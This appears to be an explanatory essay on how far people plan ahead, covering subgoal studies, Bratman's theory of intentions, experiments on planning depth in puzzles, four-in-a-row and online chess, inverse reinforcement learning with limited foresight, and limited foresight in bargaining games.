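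To test the model on people, Correa and colleagues drew 30 networks at random from the 11,117 possible connected networks of eight places. They analysed data from 806 people, who each learned one network by making 60 trips through it and then said which places they would use as subgoals. The screen showed the places in random order around a circle, so people couldn't rely on which ones looked central.

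The version of the model that best predicted people's answers searches one step deep, then starts again and searches two steps deep, and so on. It did better than two rival theories, one in which people divide a task so that they can describe the best routes as briefly as possible, and another in which they infer hidden clusters of places. But a simple measure called *betweenness centrality*, the share of shortest routes that pass through a place, predicted the answers better still. Its predictions are close to the model's, so people may use something like it as a shortcut. They are unlikely to calculate it exactly, since that requires finding the shortest routes between every pair of places.

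The evidence relies heavily on what people said about their subgoals. On earlier trips with several equally short routes, the route people took passed through the subgoal they later named 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 70.5 per cent for random choice. The instructions may also have influenced the answers, because their example of a subgoal was the midpoint of a road trip.

People also name subgoals that have no benefit under the model. In an earlier experiment by Alec Solway and colleagues, people chose where to put a bus stop in a network of two clusters, and most chose the places that joined the clusters. Correa and colleagues reported in 2020 that no subgoal makes planning more efficient in that network, and suggested that choosing a bus stop may be a different task from dividing up a plan. The model also counts the search between subgoals but not the work of choosing them, so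 it may overestimate how much effort people save.

### Settled intentions

Once people have simplified a problem in one way, they tend to keep simplifying in the same way. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* reports two experiments, with 377 and 294 adults, in which people's choices were explained by a model where they avoid both representing details and switching between representations. This would help explain *functional fixedness*, the failure to see a new use for a familiar object.

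The philosopher Michael Bratman has argued since the 1980s that some reluctance to rethink is useful. In his theory, an intention is a commitment to act that also shapes later reasoning. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned this theory into a design for artificial agents in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. They start from the fact that deliberation takes time, during which the world may change. A settled plan reduces the deliberation an agent needs by ruling out options that conflict with it and by giving the agent a definite question to work on, such as how to get to the coast by Tuesday. This works only if the agent doesn't keep reopening the plan.

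In the four-day trip, choosing the first town reduces the 81 routes to 27, and the traveller can choose the rest later. Bratman and colleagues recommend partial plans like this because an agent can't foresee enough to make distant details worth working out. For example, someone can decide to buy a book before deciding how to get to the shop or which card to use.

The agent in their design checks each new option against its plans and normally ignores any that conflict. If a second mechanism, the *filter override*, detects signs that an option deserves attention anyway, the agent deliberates about whether to change the plan. Their example is Rosie, a robot on its way to replace the picture tube in a faulty computer screen.

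| What Rosie finds | Does Rosie reconsider? | Does this pay off? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has turned the contrast down | Yes, and turns it up | Yes, it saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Yes, and repairs it | No, deciding took longer than the gain was worth |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again | Yes, and replaces it anyway | No, the plan stayed the same |
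| A spare tube that is worse than Rosie's | No | Yes |
| A spare that is slightly better and easy to compare | No | No, Rosie missed an easy gain |
| A spare that is slightly better but slow to compare | No | Yes, comparing would have delayed other work |

No filter can get all these cases right, because Rosie would have to deliberate to find out which case applied. Making the override more sensitive reduces missed opportunities but increases wasted deliberation.

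A signal that takes little effort to notice can still help a great deal. Suppose a traveller with a settled plan receives ten offers that conflict with it. One would improve the trip by 30 points and the others would not improve it at all, but considering each offer takes effort worth 5 points. Considering all ten would gain 30 points but take effort worth 50 points, so ignoring them all is better. If only the good offer and one other have a striking discount, the traveller can consider just those two and come out 20 points ahead.

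In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider an intention when a conflicting option is good enough on some feature that takes almost no effort to judge, such as price. Comparing the options' overall value would defeat the purpose, since that takes nearly as much work as deliberating.

How often an agent should reconsider its plans also depends on how fast its surroundings change. Cariani describes simulations by David Kinny and Michael Georgeff in a version of Tileworld, a grid where an agent earns points by filling holes that appear and disappear. When the world changed slowly, the best agents finished what they were doing before reconsidering, while agents that reconsidered at every clock tick did best when it changed very fast.

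### Keeping a plan that now looks worse

Suppose the traveller decided last week to go to the coast, but the mountains now look better. That decision doesn't make the coast any nicer, so it seems irrational to go there just because of it.

Bratman and colleagues reply that the comparison should include the effort of reconsidering. Suppose a traveller plans to visit the coast, which is worth 50 points to them, while the mountains are worth 53. If comparing the two properly takes 5 points' worth of effort, a traveller who deliberates and switches ends up with 48, so keeping the plan is better even though it leads to the worse destination. This reply works for a traveller who has not yet made the comparison. If a friend tells them that the mountains are worth 53, and they haven't booked anything, keeping the plan saves no effort and they should switch.

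Bratman also gives a more general reply, which Cariani quotes. He argues that keeping an intention without reflection is rational if it comes from habits of reconsidering that are reasonable to have. We judge these habits by their overall consequences. The traveller who ignores all ten offers misses one worth 30 points, but still does better than one who considers them all. Thorstad's distinction between a good procedure and a good decision applies here too, since the habit may be the best one available even though ignoring the 30-point offer was a mistake.

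Neither reply justifies keeping a plan after the traveller has clearly seen that another is better. In his later work, Bratman defends a stronger commitment to plans than saving thought would require. According to a review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that someone who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to give it up, and that ignoring this requirement is a failure of practical rationality. That is plausible when other people rely on the plan or when the new estimate may soon change again, but these are already reasons against switching. If neither applies and the mountains are still better, the earlier decision does not seem to add a reason to keep the plan.

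## Whether people look as far as the task requires

Planning happens in the head, so researchers usually have to use people's choices to infer how far ahead they look. In the main method, described by Kuperwajs and colleagues, researchers build a model of a planner with an adjustable depth, calculate how likely the model is to make a person's choices at each depth, and use as their estimate the depth that makes the whole series of choices most likely. Experiments in which people click to reveal future outcomes require less inference, but they work only where the experimenter can hide those outcomes behind buttons.

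Studies also measure depth in different units. Players in the scrolling-disk task looked a few rows ahead, while researchers count moves in games and may count subgoals in puzzles. Estimates vary widely even within chess. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) cites classic studies in which top players looked between 3.6 and 5.4 moves ahead on average, and another study in which grandmasters averaged 13.8.

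### One choice with several explanations

Suppose a traveller would get 6 points today and 2 tomorrow on the coast, or 3 today and 7 tomorrow in the mountains. The mountains are better by 10 points to 8, but at least three kinds of traveller would go to the coast.

| Traveller | How coast and mountains compare | Choice if the mountains' second day were worth 20 | Choice if the original offer came up many times |
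|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at today | 6 and 3 | Coast | Always the coast |
| Looks at both days but misjudges the second, this time taking 7 for 4 | 8 and 7 | Almost always the mountains | Sometimes the mountains |
| Looks at both days but cares half as much about tomorrow | 7 and 6.5 | Mountains | Always the coast |

Someone who sees only the original choice can't tell whether the traveller has a short horizon, a noisy estimate or a different goal. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter has to change the payoffs and have the traveller choose again. If a model leaves out noise or impatience, either one may be mistaken for shallow planning when the model is fitted.

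Kryven, Yu and colleagues (2024) faced this problem with mazes in *Approximate planning in spatial search*. People looked for an exit hidden under one of many black tiles and tried to reach it in as few steps as possible. The tiles lay in rooms that people could see into only from certain spots. Given a small room nearby and a larger one further off, people chose the nearby room more often than the best plan would. They may have given too little thought to the long walk that follows if the exit isn't there. They may have overrated small probabilities, which would make a small room look nearly as promising as a large one. Or they may simply have gone to the nearest room.

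One maze separated these explanations. It had two rooms, each five steps away and each hiding six tiles. The exit could be up to two steps further on in the compact room and up to six in the long room. A person who followed the best plan, used the nearest-room rule or distorted the probabilities would have no preference between the rooms. A person who gave later steps less weight would prefer the compact room, and 71 per cent of people searched it first (68 per cent when the maze appeared again, rotated).

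Kryven and colleagues take this as evidence of a short horizon. However, their model creates a short horizon by multiplying later costs by a discount factor, and the same formula describes someone who looks all the way ahead but cares less about later steps. Response times help somewhat to separate the two explanations. In the second experiment, people whose fitted discount factor was closer to 1 took longer before their first move and spent less time on later ones, as they would if they planned more at the start. But in the same experiment, which used larger mazes, the model with distorted probabilities matched people's first choices best, and Kryven and colleagues don't single out one model as the best.

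### Puzzles that require a known depth

Eluchans and colleagues avoided part of the problem by designing puzzles whose required planning depth they knew. Each puzzle appeared on a phone as a grid with a starting point and up to eight gems. People traced a path, trying to collect every gem without passing through any point twice. They had 60 seconds, earned more points the sooner they finished, and could back up if they got stuck.

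Depth means the number of gems in the current plan. A simulated planner of depth n considers every path that collects n gems, follows the shortest one to its end, and then plans again. Because the planner can't back up, if the nearest gem lies at the end of a blind alley, a planner of depth one goes straight there and gets stuck. A planner of depth two considers only paths through two gems, and none of these can start with the gem in the blind alley, so it leaves that gem for later. The depth a puzzle requires is the smallest n at which the planner has any chance of finishing. The required depth ranged from one to eight across the 90 puzzles.

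The researchers recruited 160 people and analysed the 65 who tried at least 80 puzzles. They counted how many gems each person collected before first backing up, then tested which of eight simulated planners best predicted these counts. The best predictor was most often the planner of depth one for puzzles that required one gem of foresight, the planner of depth two for puzzles that required two, and so on up to eight. No fixed depth predicted people's first plans across all puzzles as well as the minimum sufficient depth did. This held on small and large grids, and whether or not the puzzle offered double points.

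The case for adaptive depth is weaker once the model includes mistakes. People's results varied more than those of the simulated planners, and Eluchans and colleagues got a much better fit by letting the planners make some moves at random. The planner with the minimum sufficient depth was still most often the best fit within each group of puzzles. But over all the puzzles, the researchers could no longer distinguish a planner that adapts its depth from one that always plans eight gems ahead. The best-fitting amount of randomness also rose with the required depth, so people may have tried to plan the whole route every time and made more mistakes on harder puzzles.

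It is also unclear how people could know the required depth before solving the puzzle. A glance at the grid might give them a rough idea. Or they might start with a short plan and extend it until it seems to avoid a dead end. They would then reach the right depth by stopping at the first plan that worked, without judging how much planning the puzzle needed.

Part of the apparent depth could also come from a habit of keeping options open. People preferred points with many connections to other well-connected points, even when a shorter path was available. Someone who does this will run into fewer dead ends without looking further ahead. Of seven measures used to predict which points people would pass through, the one based on shortest paths did worst, below even a random choice among usable points, yet all eight simulated planners follow shortest paths.

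The 65 people may also have been unusually able or keen, since the analysis left out anyone who gave up early. The analysis covers only first plans, although backing up and trying again is an ordinary part of solving puzzles.

### Practice at four-in-a-row

The gem puzzles were new each time, so they say little about what practice does to planning depth. Four-in-a-row is simple enough for researchers to model individual moves and hard enough that people keep improving. The model that van Opheusden and colleagues fitted to players chooses a move as follows:

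1. It overlooks some of the patterns on the board at random, as an inattentive player might.
2. It scores each possible move by counting the remaining patterns, such as three pieces in a line with the fourth square free, and adds some noise.
3. It drops moves that score far below the best one.
4. It finds the line of play that looks best for both sides so far, and extends that line by one move.
5. It repeats the scoring, dropping and extending until it stops at random, then plays the best move it has found.

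Planning depth is the number of moves, counting both players, in the best line when the model stops searching. The researchers fit the model to each person's choices by adjusting its weights, how often it overlooks patterns, how much it searches and its threshold for dropping moves.

Several tests suggest that people do something like this. The model predicted 41 per cent of moves it had not been fitted to, well above chance. Thirty observers who knew the game could hardly tell its moves from human ones; they were right 55 per cent of the time. The model also predicted timing and gaze data that had not been used to fit it. Players tended to take longer where the model built a larger tree, and the empty squares that ten players looked at correlated with those the model searched (0.54 on average).

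In the main experiment on learning, 30 people played for about three and a half hours over five sessions. Their fitted depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, although they also played faster. Among 1,000 users of a phone app, chosen at random from those who had played at least 100 games, depth rose by nearly one move between their first 20 games and their last 20.

Deeper planning accounted for only part of the improvement. Players in the five-session experiment gained 90 points on the Elo scale, on which a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. The players' weights for the patterns got slightly worse, which lowered their rating by about seven points. App users, who started with poorer weights, improved theirs.

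Another 30 people played with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Their fitted depth rose with the time allowed, by about 0.6 of a move from 5 seconds to 20, as it should if the measure reflects how much people compute. But they played no better with more time. According to the model, they overlooked more patterns at the 20-second limit, which cancelled the benefit of looking further. That may be right, but the rate of overlooking was fitted to the same moves as depth, so these data don't test the explanation independently.

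For most people the fitted depth was between four and six moves, more than players reported. Noise adds up along each line, so the later moves in a plan are much vaguer than the first few. The model also stops at random and often continues searching after its choice has settled. When the researchers added a rule for stopping once further search was unlikely to change the move, the estimates fell. Researchers can't tell from choices alone where people set that threshold. Fitted depth rose with practice under a range of thresholds and several versions of the model, so the increase is more secure than any particular number of moves.

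### Search and recognition

The debate about whether experts mainly look further ahead or recognise more began with chess. In the 1940s Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud and found no difference in how stronger and weaker players searched, but the stronger players remembered positions better. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed that strong players were better at reconstructing legal positions, and concluded that these players store familiar groups of pieces as single units.

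Researchers can test how much chess players rely on search by giving them less time for it. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* reports that a top grandmaster's rated skill was only slightly lower when playing half a dozen grandmasters at once than under tournament conditions, which allow far more time per move. This suggests that recognition accounts for much of the player's strength. However, Kuperwajs and colleagues describe experiments in which time pressure, or having to count backwards while playing, hurt experts more than novices, as expected if experts depend more on search.

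Gobet and Waters (2023), in their commentary *Searching for answers*, present the four-in-a-row research as a contribution to this debate and point out that the game is relatively simple. This matters because four-in-a-row has few patterns to learn, and a beginner can guess most of them from the rules. Chess has many patterns that players discover only through long study, so recognition has more room to improve. Van Opheusden and colleagues themselves expect that experts in games like chess also know more about which features matter.

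Recognition may support search rather than compete with it. In a memory test, people who had played four-in-a-row were better than newcomers at reconstructing the patterns the model uses to score positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that better recognition lets players judge each position faster and so look at more positions in the same time. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* had earlier proposed something similar for chess, where stored patterns with slots for variable details could help a player keep track of imagined positions. A greater fitted depth could then result from better recognition rather than from a decision to plan more.

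### The first game

People who have never played a game lack both stored patterns and practice at searching. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 1,000 such people using 121 variants of noughts and crosses. The variants differ in board size, the length of the winning line and rules such as a double move for the second player. In some, a player who completes a line loses.

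Their model of a beginner looks one step ahead. It scores each legal move by how far the move advances the player's own line and how much it blocks the opponent's. It then picks a move at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. To judge a game it has not played, the model plays a few imaginary games against itself and counts the results.

In one experiment, 238 people read the rules and estimated how likely a draw was and how often the first player would win. The table shows how much of the variation in their average estimates each model explained. The ceiling for any model is about 82 per cent, because that is how well estimates from one half of the group predicted those from the other.

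| Simulated players | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| One step of lookahead, with some randomness | 81% |
| One step of lookahead, always the best-scoring move | 53% |
| About five steps, with a more refined evaluation | 65% |
| Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations | 60% |
| Random moves | 47% |

The five-step player differs from the beginner in both evaluation and depth, but the fit was also worse when the researchers changed only depth. They estimated how many games people imagine from the spread of answers, since estimates based on one or two imagined games vary more than estimates based on fifty. Assuming about six games per judgement reproduced the spread best.

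Another 302 people played some of the games against each other, each game only once. The one-step model explained their moves best in 37 of 41 games. These included ordinary noughts and crosses, which most people already know, though the model did less well there and on some games where completing a line loses. Late in a game, models that looked further ahead did about as well as the one-step model. Fewer legal moves remain by then, so each extra step of search takes less work. People may also try harder when the result is close.

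Beginners who look one step ahead will miss many good moves, so they don't look far enough to play optimally. For judging whether a game is fair, though, their method was fairly accurate and took little effort. In the 78 games for which the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play, people's estimates shared 62 per cent of their variation with that result. The five-step model examined about 500 times as many positions as the one-step model.

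These results are hard to compare directly with four-in-a-row, where people had a fitted depth of about five moves in their first session. People may learn to look further within their first few games, but part of the difference in depth probably comes from the models. The four-in-a-row model follows one promising line and often extends it after the choice has settled, while the beginner model compares all legal moves at a single step.

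### When chess players stop to think

Estimates of depth show how much people plan but not whether they plan more where it helps. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) examines this question using more than 12 million games from Lichess, a website that records how long each move takes.

They estimated the benefit of thinking with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. For each position, they found the move Stockfish prefers after looking one step ahead, which stands for what a player might do without thinking. They then used a search to depth 15 to find the best move and to judge both moves. The benefit is

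ΔU = U(best move after deep search) − U(move preferred at a glance)

where U is the player's estimated chance of winning after the move, according to the deep search. In one of the paper's examples, the quick search recommends taking a pawn with the queen, but the deep search reveals that this lets the opponent sacrifice a rook and force checkmate. Thinking is worth a lot there. If both searches recommend the same move, the benefit is zero.

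In every time format, players took longer over moves where the benefit was greater. They spent about 0.7 seconds more on moves with a benefit of 0.4 than on moves with no benefit in one-minute games, and 6.7 seconds more in ten-minute games. Stronger players matched their time to the benefit more closely, although the effect was modest. This effect also appeared when the researchers replaced the quick Stockfish search with a program trained to imitate weaker players, so it doesn't arise just because strong players resemble Stockfish.

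ΔU depends on the result of thinking, which the player doesn't know beforehand, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit. They treated the deep value of each leading move as uncertain, with a bell curve centred on the quick estimate, and averaged the benefit over the possible results of the search. This is the one-step gain described earlier, with a full search as the single computation. The expected benefit predicted thinking time better than ΔU did. Players also thought longer when the expected benefit was high even if the actual benefit was zero, as they should if they can't tell in advance that the search will confirm their first choice.

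The expected benefit still depends on something players can't know, because the width of each bell curve is the actual gap between the quick and deep values. The calculation therefore assumes that players know how wrong their first impression may be, though not in which direction. Some of the pattern may also have a simpler explanation. Positions in which quick and deep searches disagree tend to be complicated, and players may take longer because they are confused rather than because they sense that thinking will help. Russek and colleagues claim only that players spend time roughly as if they had calculated the benefit.

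Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, compared two positions that had each come up more than 12,000 times. In one, thinking offered no benefit, and in the other it raised the chance of winning by about 0.15. Players in slower games thought longer, especially in the position where thinking helped. Their moves improved with more time only in that position, and weaker players improved the most. Because there were only two positions, other differences between them could have contributed. But the comparison shows that extra thinking time was associated with better moves where better moves were available, which a correlation between benefit and time would not show.

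### Can a fitted cost excuse anything?

As with the click experiments, a researcher who can freely choose the cost of thinking can make almost any depth of planning look optimal. Suppose looking one step ahead improves a decision by 8 points, and the next three steps add 4, 2 and 1. The best depth is one step if each step costs 5 points, two steps if each costs 3, and three steps if each costs 1.5.

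A second task can test the fitted cost. Suppose each step in it gains half as much as in the first, so the steps gain 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 points. Someone who looks one step ahead in the first task must have a cost between 4 and 8 points per step, and should look no further ahead in the second. If they look three steps ahead in the second task, their cost must be between 0.5 and 1. No single cost fits both tasks, so this person isn't trading effort against reward in the way the account describes. The researcher can fit a separate cost to each task, but then the account no longer predicts how far someone will look ahead in one task from how far they looked in another.

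If people thought longest where thinking helped least, or planned less when higher stakes made planning more rewarding, that would count against the account even if nobody knew exactly how demanding planning is. Most of the evidence so far shows the opposite. In the two-step experiments, people planned more at higher stakes only in the version where planning increased their rewards.

The best safeguard is to measure the cost of time separately. Russek and colleagues note that most earlier studies assumed a value for it instead. Many used the average reward a person earns per unit of time, which suits tasks where people try to earn as much as possible per minute. But a chess player is trying to win before the clock runs out, so a second matters more in some situations than in others. Russek and colleagues measured the cost of time in online chess, and a simple model based on it reproduced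 the general pattern of how thinking time varied.

Even with a measured cost, researchers can make behaviour look rational through their assumptions about which mental operations the person has available and what the person believes about the benefit of thinking. If a player wastes time on a position where thinking can't help, a researcher can reply that the player couldn't have known that. This reply is often correct, but an account that always relied on it would be as hard to refute as one with a freely chosen cost. The account becomes testable if the researcher specifies in advance which positions should look uncertain, for example by asking other players of similar strength for a quick judgement.

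### Working out what a limited planner wants

The same ambiguity matters to anyone who tries to infer people's goals from their behaviour. The traveller in the earlier example chose the coast, worth 6 points today and 2 tomorrow, over mountains worth 3 points today. An observer who doesn't know what the second mountain day is worth to the traveller, but assumes complete planning, will conclude that it is worth less than 5 points. But if the traveller looked only at today, the second day's value didn't affect the choice, so the observer can't infer it. A travel agent who wrongly assumed complete planning would keep recommending the coast to someone who would have enjoyed the mountains more.

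*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for inferring rewards from behaviour. The standard version assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future and choose somewhat randomly, favouring better actions. But many combinations of rewards and planning methods produce the same behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that even a preference for simpler explanations isn't enough to identify the right combination, so the observer needs a further assumption about how people plan.

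Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas proposed in 2023 to treat the amount of planning as a hidden quantity, a *latent inference budget*, and to infer it together with the goal. The probability of an action is then an average over possible budgets:

P(action | goal) = Σ P(budget) × P(action | goal, budget)

For example, suppose the observer thinks the second mountain day is equally likely to be worth 3 or 7 points, and that the traveller is equally likely to look one or two days ahead. Only a traveller who values that day at 7 and looks two days ahead would choose the mountains. If the traveller takes the coast, three equally likely combinations remain, and the chance that the day is worth 7 falls from a half to a third. An observer who assumed the traveller looks two days ahead would put that chance at zero.

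Other choices can narrow this down. If the same traveller later accepts a dull first day to get a second day they are known to enjoy, they evidently look two days ahead. If they also did so on the earlier trip, the mountain day must be worth 3. Jacob and colleagues used their method to infer goals from routes, intended meanings from what people said, and moves in human chess games. It did at least as well as standard models that treat departures from the best action as random error. The inferred budgets rose with chess players' skill.

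A single budget per person may still be too simple, since people look further ahead in some situations than in others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let planning depth change from moment to moment. They trained several simulated planners that share rewards but differ in how many steps of reward they add up directly before relying on a learned estimate of the rest. A separate network sets how much weight each planner gets in a given situation.

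The data came from 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The table shows how often people took the action each method gave the highest probability, in episodes not used for training.

| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, no limit on foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depths in a fixed mix within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
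| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation without inferring any rewards | 68.9% | 79.4% |

In the crossing task, most of the improvement over the standard method came simply from limiting foresight. On the highway, more of it came from letting the planning depth vary with the situation. Direct imitation predicted actions best in both tasks, but it doesn't estimate what people wanted.

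Nobody knows people's true rewards, so better predictions of their actions don't show that the method inferred their goals more accurately. The rewards it inferred correlated with those from the standard method at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking. The inferred depths are also uncertain. More anxious people varied their planning depth less in the crossing task, but the correlation was weak and no longer statistically reliable once the researchers controlled for task scores. More impulsive people shifted to shallower planning near cars in one task and to deeper planning in the other, though the first link was not statistically reliable. On the highway, that shift was only weakly reproducible when the researchers retrained the system.

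Kim and colleagues suggest testing the measure by changing how far people can look ahead, for instance with time pressure. If the method separates goals from planning, hurrying the same people should reduce their inferred planning depth and leave their inferred rewards roughly unchanged.

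## Looking ahead when other people also plan

In bargaining and competition, the result of a person's action depends on what someone else chooses, and that choice may depend on how far ahead the other person looks. If it does, the best planning depth for one person depends partly on the other's. Planning a trip around a bus timetable is different, because the timetable stays the same however carefully the traveller studies it.

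### Solving a bargain from the end

In *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses*, Camerer, Johnson and colleagues (1993) used a game in which two people, here called Anna and Ben, divide a sum that shrinks each time they fail to agree. In round 1, Anna proposes how to divide $5.00. If Ben refuses, he proposes how to divide $2.50 in round 2. If Anna refuses, she proposes how to divide $1.25 in round 3, and if Ben refuses again, neither gets anything.

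*Backward induction* starts with the last round and works back. Suppose both players care only about their own money, and accept an offer if refusing would not get them more. In round 3, Anna could keep the whole $1.25. In round 2, Ben would have to offer her $1.25, leaving $1.25 for himself. So in round 1 Anna needs to offer him only $1.25, and she keeps $3.75. Economists call this solution the *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, because at every point in the game, each player's plan for the rest of it is the best reply to the other's.

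If Anna looks less far ahead, she treats the last round she considers as the end of the game.

| Rounds Anna considers | What she thinks Ben can get by refusing | Her offer |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Rounds 1 and 2 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| All three | $1.25 | $1.25 |

With a depth of two rounds, Anna offers too much because she overlooks her own chance to refuse in round 2. But whether $2.50 is too much depends on how far ahead Ben looks. Suppose Anna considers all three rounds and offers $1.25, while Ben looks only two rounds ahead. Ben expects to keep $2.50 in round 2, so he refuses. Once round 2 begins, he can see round 3 and realises that he has to offer Anna $1.25. Both end up with $1.25, which is what Ben would have got by accepting, but $2.50 less than Anna would have kept. With a depth of two rounds, she would have offered him half at the start and kept $2.50.

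Anna wrongly assumed that Ben looked as far ahead as she did. If p is the probability that he looks only two rounds ahead, offering $1.25 earns her 3.75 − 2.5p dollars on average, so she should offer $2.50 instead if p is above one half.

### Betting on an opponent's mistake

People adjust to an opponent's foresight. Rampal (2020), in *Opponent’s Foresight and Optimal Choices*, used a game in which two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever takes the last item loses. The second mover can always win by making each pair of moves add up to four. Before the game, both players say whether they want to go first or second, and a random draw decides whose choice counts. The winner gets 500 units as first mover but only 200 as second mover, and the loser gets 50. Going first is worthwhile if the opponent has more than a one-in-three chance of making a mistake,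 since 500/3 + 50 × 2/3 = 200.

Seventy-four people practised for 12 rounds, and the share who chose to go first fell from 78.4 to 2.7 per cent. Then 80 newcomers joined them. The experienced players were more likely to choose to go first when they knew their opponent was a newcomer. They won all 15 of the games in which they went first and an opponent's mistake let them win, so they weren't choosing to go first out of generosity. In the first two mixed rounds, they earned more on average by going first (216 units) than by going second (194), but the newcomers soon learned and going second became the better choice.

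In another experiment, players weren't told who was new but saw how each opponent had just done in a similar game against a computer. Experienced players were more likely to choose to go first against someone who had lost.

### Jehiel's limited foresight

In these examples, a player with short foresight can misjudge what happens next. Jehiel (1995), in *Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games*, instead studied players whose forecasts are short but correct. Two players take turns. Player i forecasts the next nᵢ periods and chooses the action with the highest average payoff over them. The players are in a *limited forecast equilibrium* if their forecasts match what happens.

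Unlike in ordinary look-ahead, a player also has to forecast their own later actions. *Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Learning* (Jehiel, 2003) gives an example with one person, who can stop and gain 1 point or continue and gain nothing at that step. After continuing, the person can take 2 points and then lose at least half a point, or take nothing and then choose between gaining 2 points and losing 1. The best plan is to continue, take nothing, and then gain 2.

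Someone who looks one period ahead in the ordinary way continues because they intend to take the 2 points at the next choice. When they get there, they see the loss that would follow and take nothing instead. A player in Jehiel's equilibrium has learned from experience that they would take nothing at that point. They have no forecast for the last choice, so they give its two results equal weight. Continuing therefore seems worth half a point, so they stop and take 1 point.

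In this example, the person with the wrong forecast gets 2 points and the person with the correct one gets only 1. Jehiel's argument for correct forecasts is that people learn. Someone who plays repeatedly will notice that they never carry out their plan, and will probably stop believing in it.

Longer foresight can also leave a player worse off because the opponent reacts to it. In another of Jehiel's examples, Anna chooses between U and D and Ben between L and R. They take turns, and each choice stands until that player's next turn. In every period, they receive the payoffs for their current pair of choices.

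| | Ben's choice is L | Ben's choice is R |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's choice is U | Anna 1, Ben 1 | Anna 2, Ben 2 |
| Anna's choice is D | Anna 3, Ben 5 | Anna 1, Ben 6 |

If Anna considers only the current period, she responds to R by switching to U, which gives her 2 points instead of 1. Ben looks one period ahead and sees that R would give him 6 points and then 2, while L gives him 5 each period, so he stays with L. Anna then averages 3 points.

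If Anna has perfect foresight, she expects Ben to return to L after playing R, so she does better by staying with D. Ben can then alternate between L and R without her switching. His average rises from 5 points to 5.5, and Anna's falls from 3 to 2. Her forecasts are correct, unlike the estimates that made deeper minimax search harmful in Pearl's game. She does worse because she no longer has the short-sighted reaction that discouraged Ben from playing R. Jehiel notes that in a two-player zero-sum game against an opponent with perfect foresight, a player does at least as well with perfect foresight as with shorter foresight.

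Players in Jehiel's equilibrium forecast what others will do without needing to know how far ahead those others look. Later theories let players reason about how far ahead others look. In Turrini (2015), *Computing rational decisions in extensive games with limited foresight*, players form a model of an opponent's foresight and try to exploit it. Rampal allows players to be uncertain how far ahead an opponent looks. This model fitted the experiments better than the two main alternatives, which were level-k reasoning and a model in which players make random errors, but less often when an error would reduce their payoff more.

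### Steps in time and steps in reasoning

*Level-k* models also describe people who stop reasoning early, but the steps of reasoning aren't moves in time. *Measuring cognition in economic decisions* (Crawford, 2015) describes a version in which a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on.

Suppose everyone in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100 at the same moment, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. A level-1 player assumes the others choose at random, which gives an average of 50, and picks 33. A level-2 player expects the others to pick 33 and so picks 22. The players have no later moves to plan, and each step of reasoning is about what other people think. A solo traveller who plans two weeks day by day looks 14 steps ahead without reasoning about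 anyone else's thoughts.

The difference matters in Rampal's box game. With seven items left, taking two guarantees a win, while taking three lets a careful opponent win. No belief about the opponent makes taking three better, so only a level-0 player should do it. But a level-0 player chooses at random, and so should make mistakes throughout the game. In their first four rounds, players who later formed the experienced group made mistakes on 21 to 35 per cent of moves with six to eight items left, but on about 2 per cent or fewer with two to four left. Limited foresight explains this pattern, because near the end of the game even a short plan reaches the last item.

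Levels of reasoning about other players can overlap with planning depth. In Ho and Su's *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Games* (2010), players choose among levels in games with several moves, and an infinitely high level corresponds to backward induction. Some researchers also use "level" for the number of rounds a bargainer looks ahead, which is a planning depth.

### Short foresight or fairness?

In the bargaining game, looking two rounds ahead leads Anna to offer $2.50, which is also an equal split. An observer who sees only the offer can't tell whether she has overlooked round 3 or wants to be fair. Anna might also make a generous offer because she expects Ben to reject an unfair one out of spite.

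In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (2002), Johnson, Camerer and colleagues used process tracing to separate these explanations. They hid the sum for each round in a box on a screen, and people could open the boxes one at a time, as often as they liked. The sums varied slightly between games and people couldn't write them down, so they had to look again in each game. Someone using backward induction should start with round 3 and work back to round 1.

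Most people did nearly the opposite. *Look-ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul* (Crawford, 2006) reports that 19 per cent never looked at the sum for round 2 and 10 per cent never looked at the sum for round 3, so they can't have used those sums to work out their offers. People spent 60 to 75 per cent of their looking time on round 1, 20 to 30 per cent on round 2 and only 5 to 10 per cent on round 3. Those who looked more at later rounds tended to make offers closer to the equilibrium, but the link was weak.

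Some people then bargained with a computer that they knew would play the equilibrium, first without instruction and then after a lesson in backward induction. The working-paper version by Johnson and colleagues gives the average offers:

| Who received the offer | Average offer |
|---|---|
| Another person | $2.11 |
| The computer | $1.84 |
| The computer, after the lesson | $1.22 |

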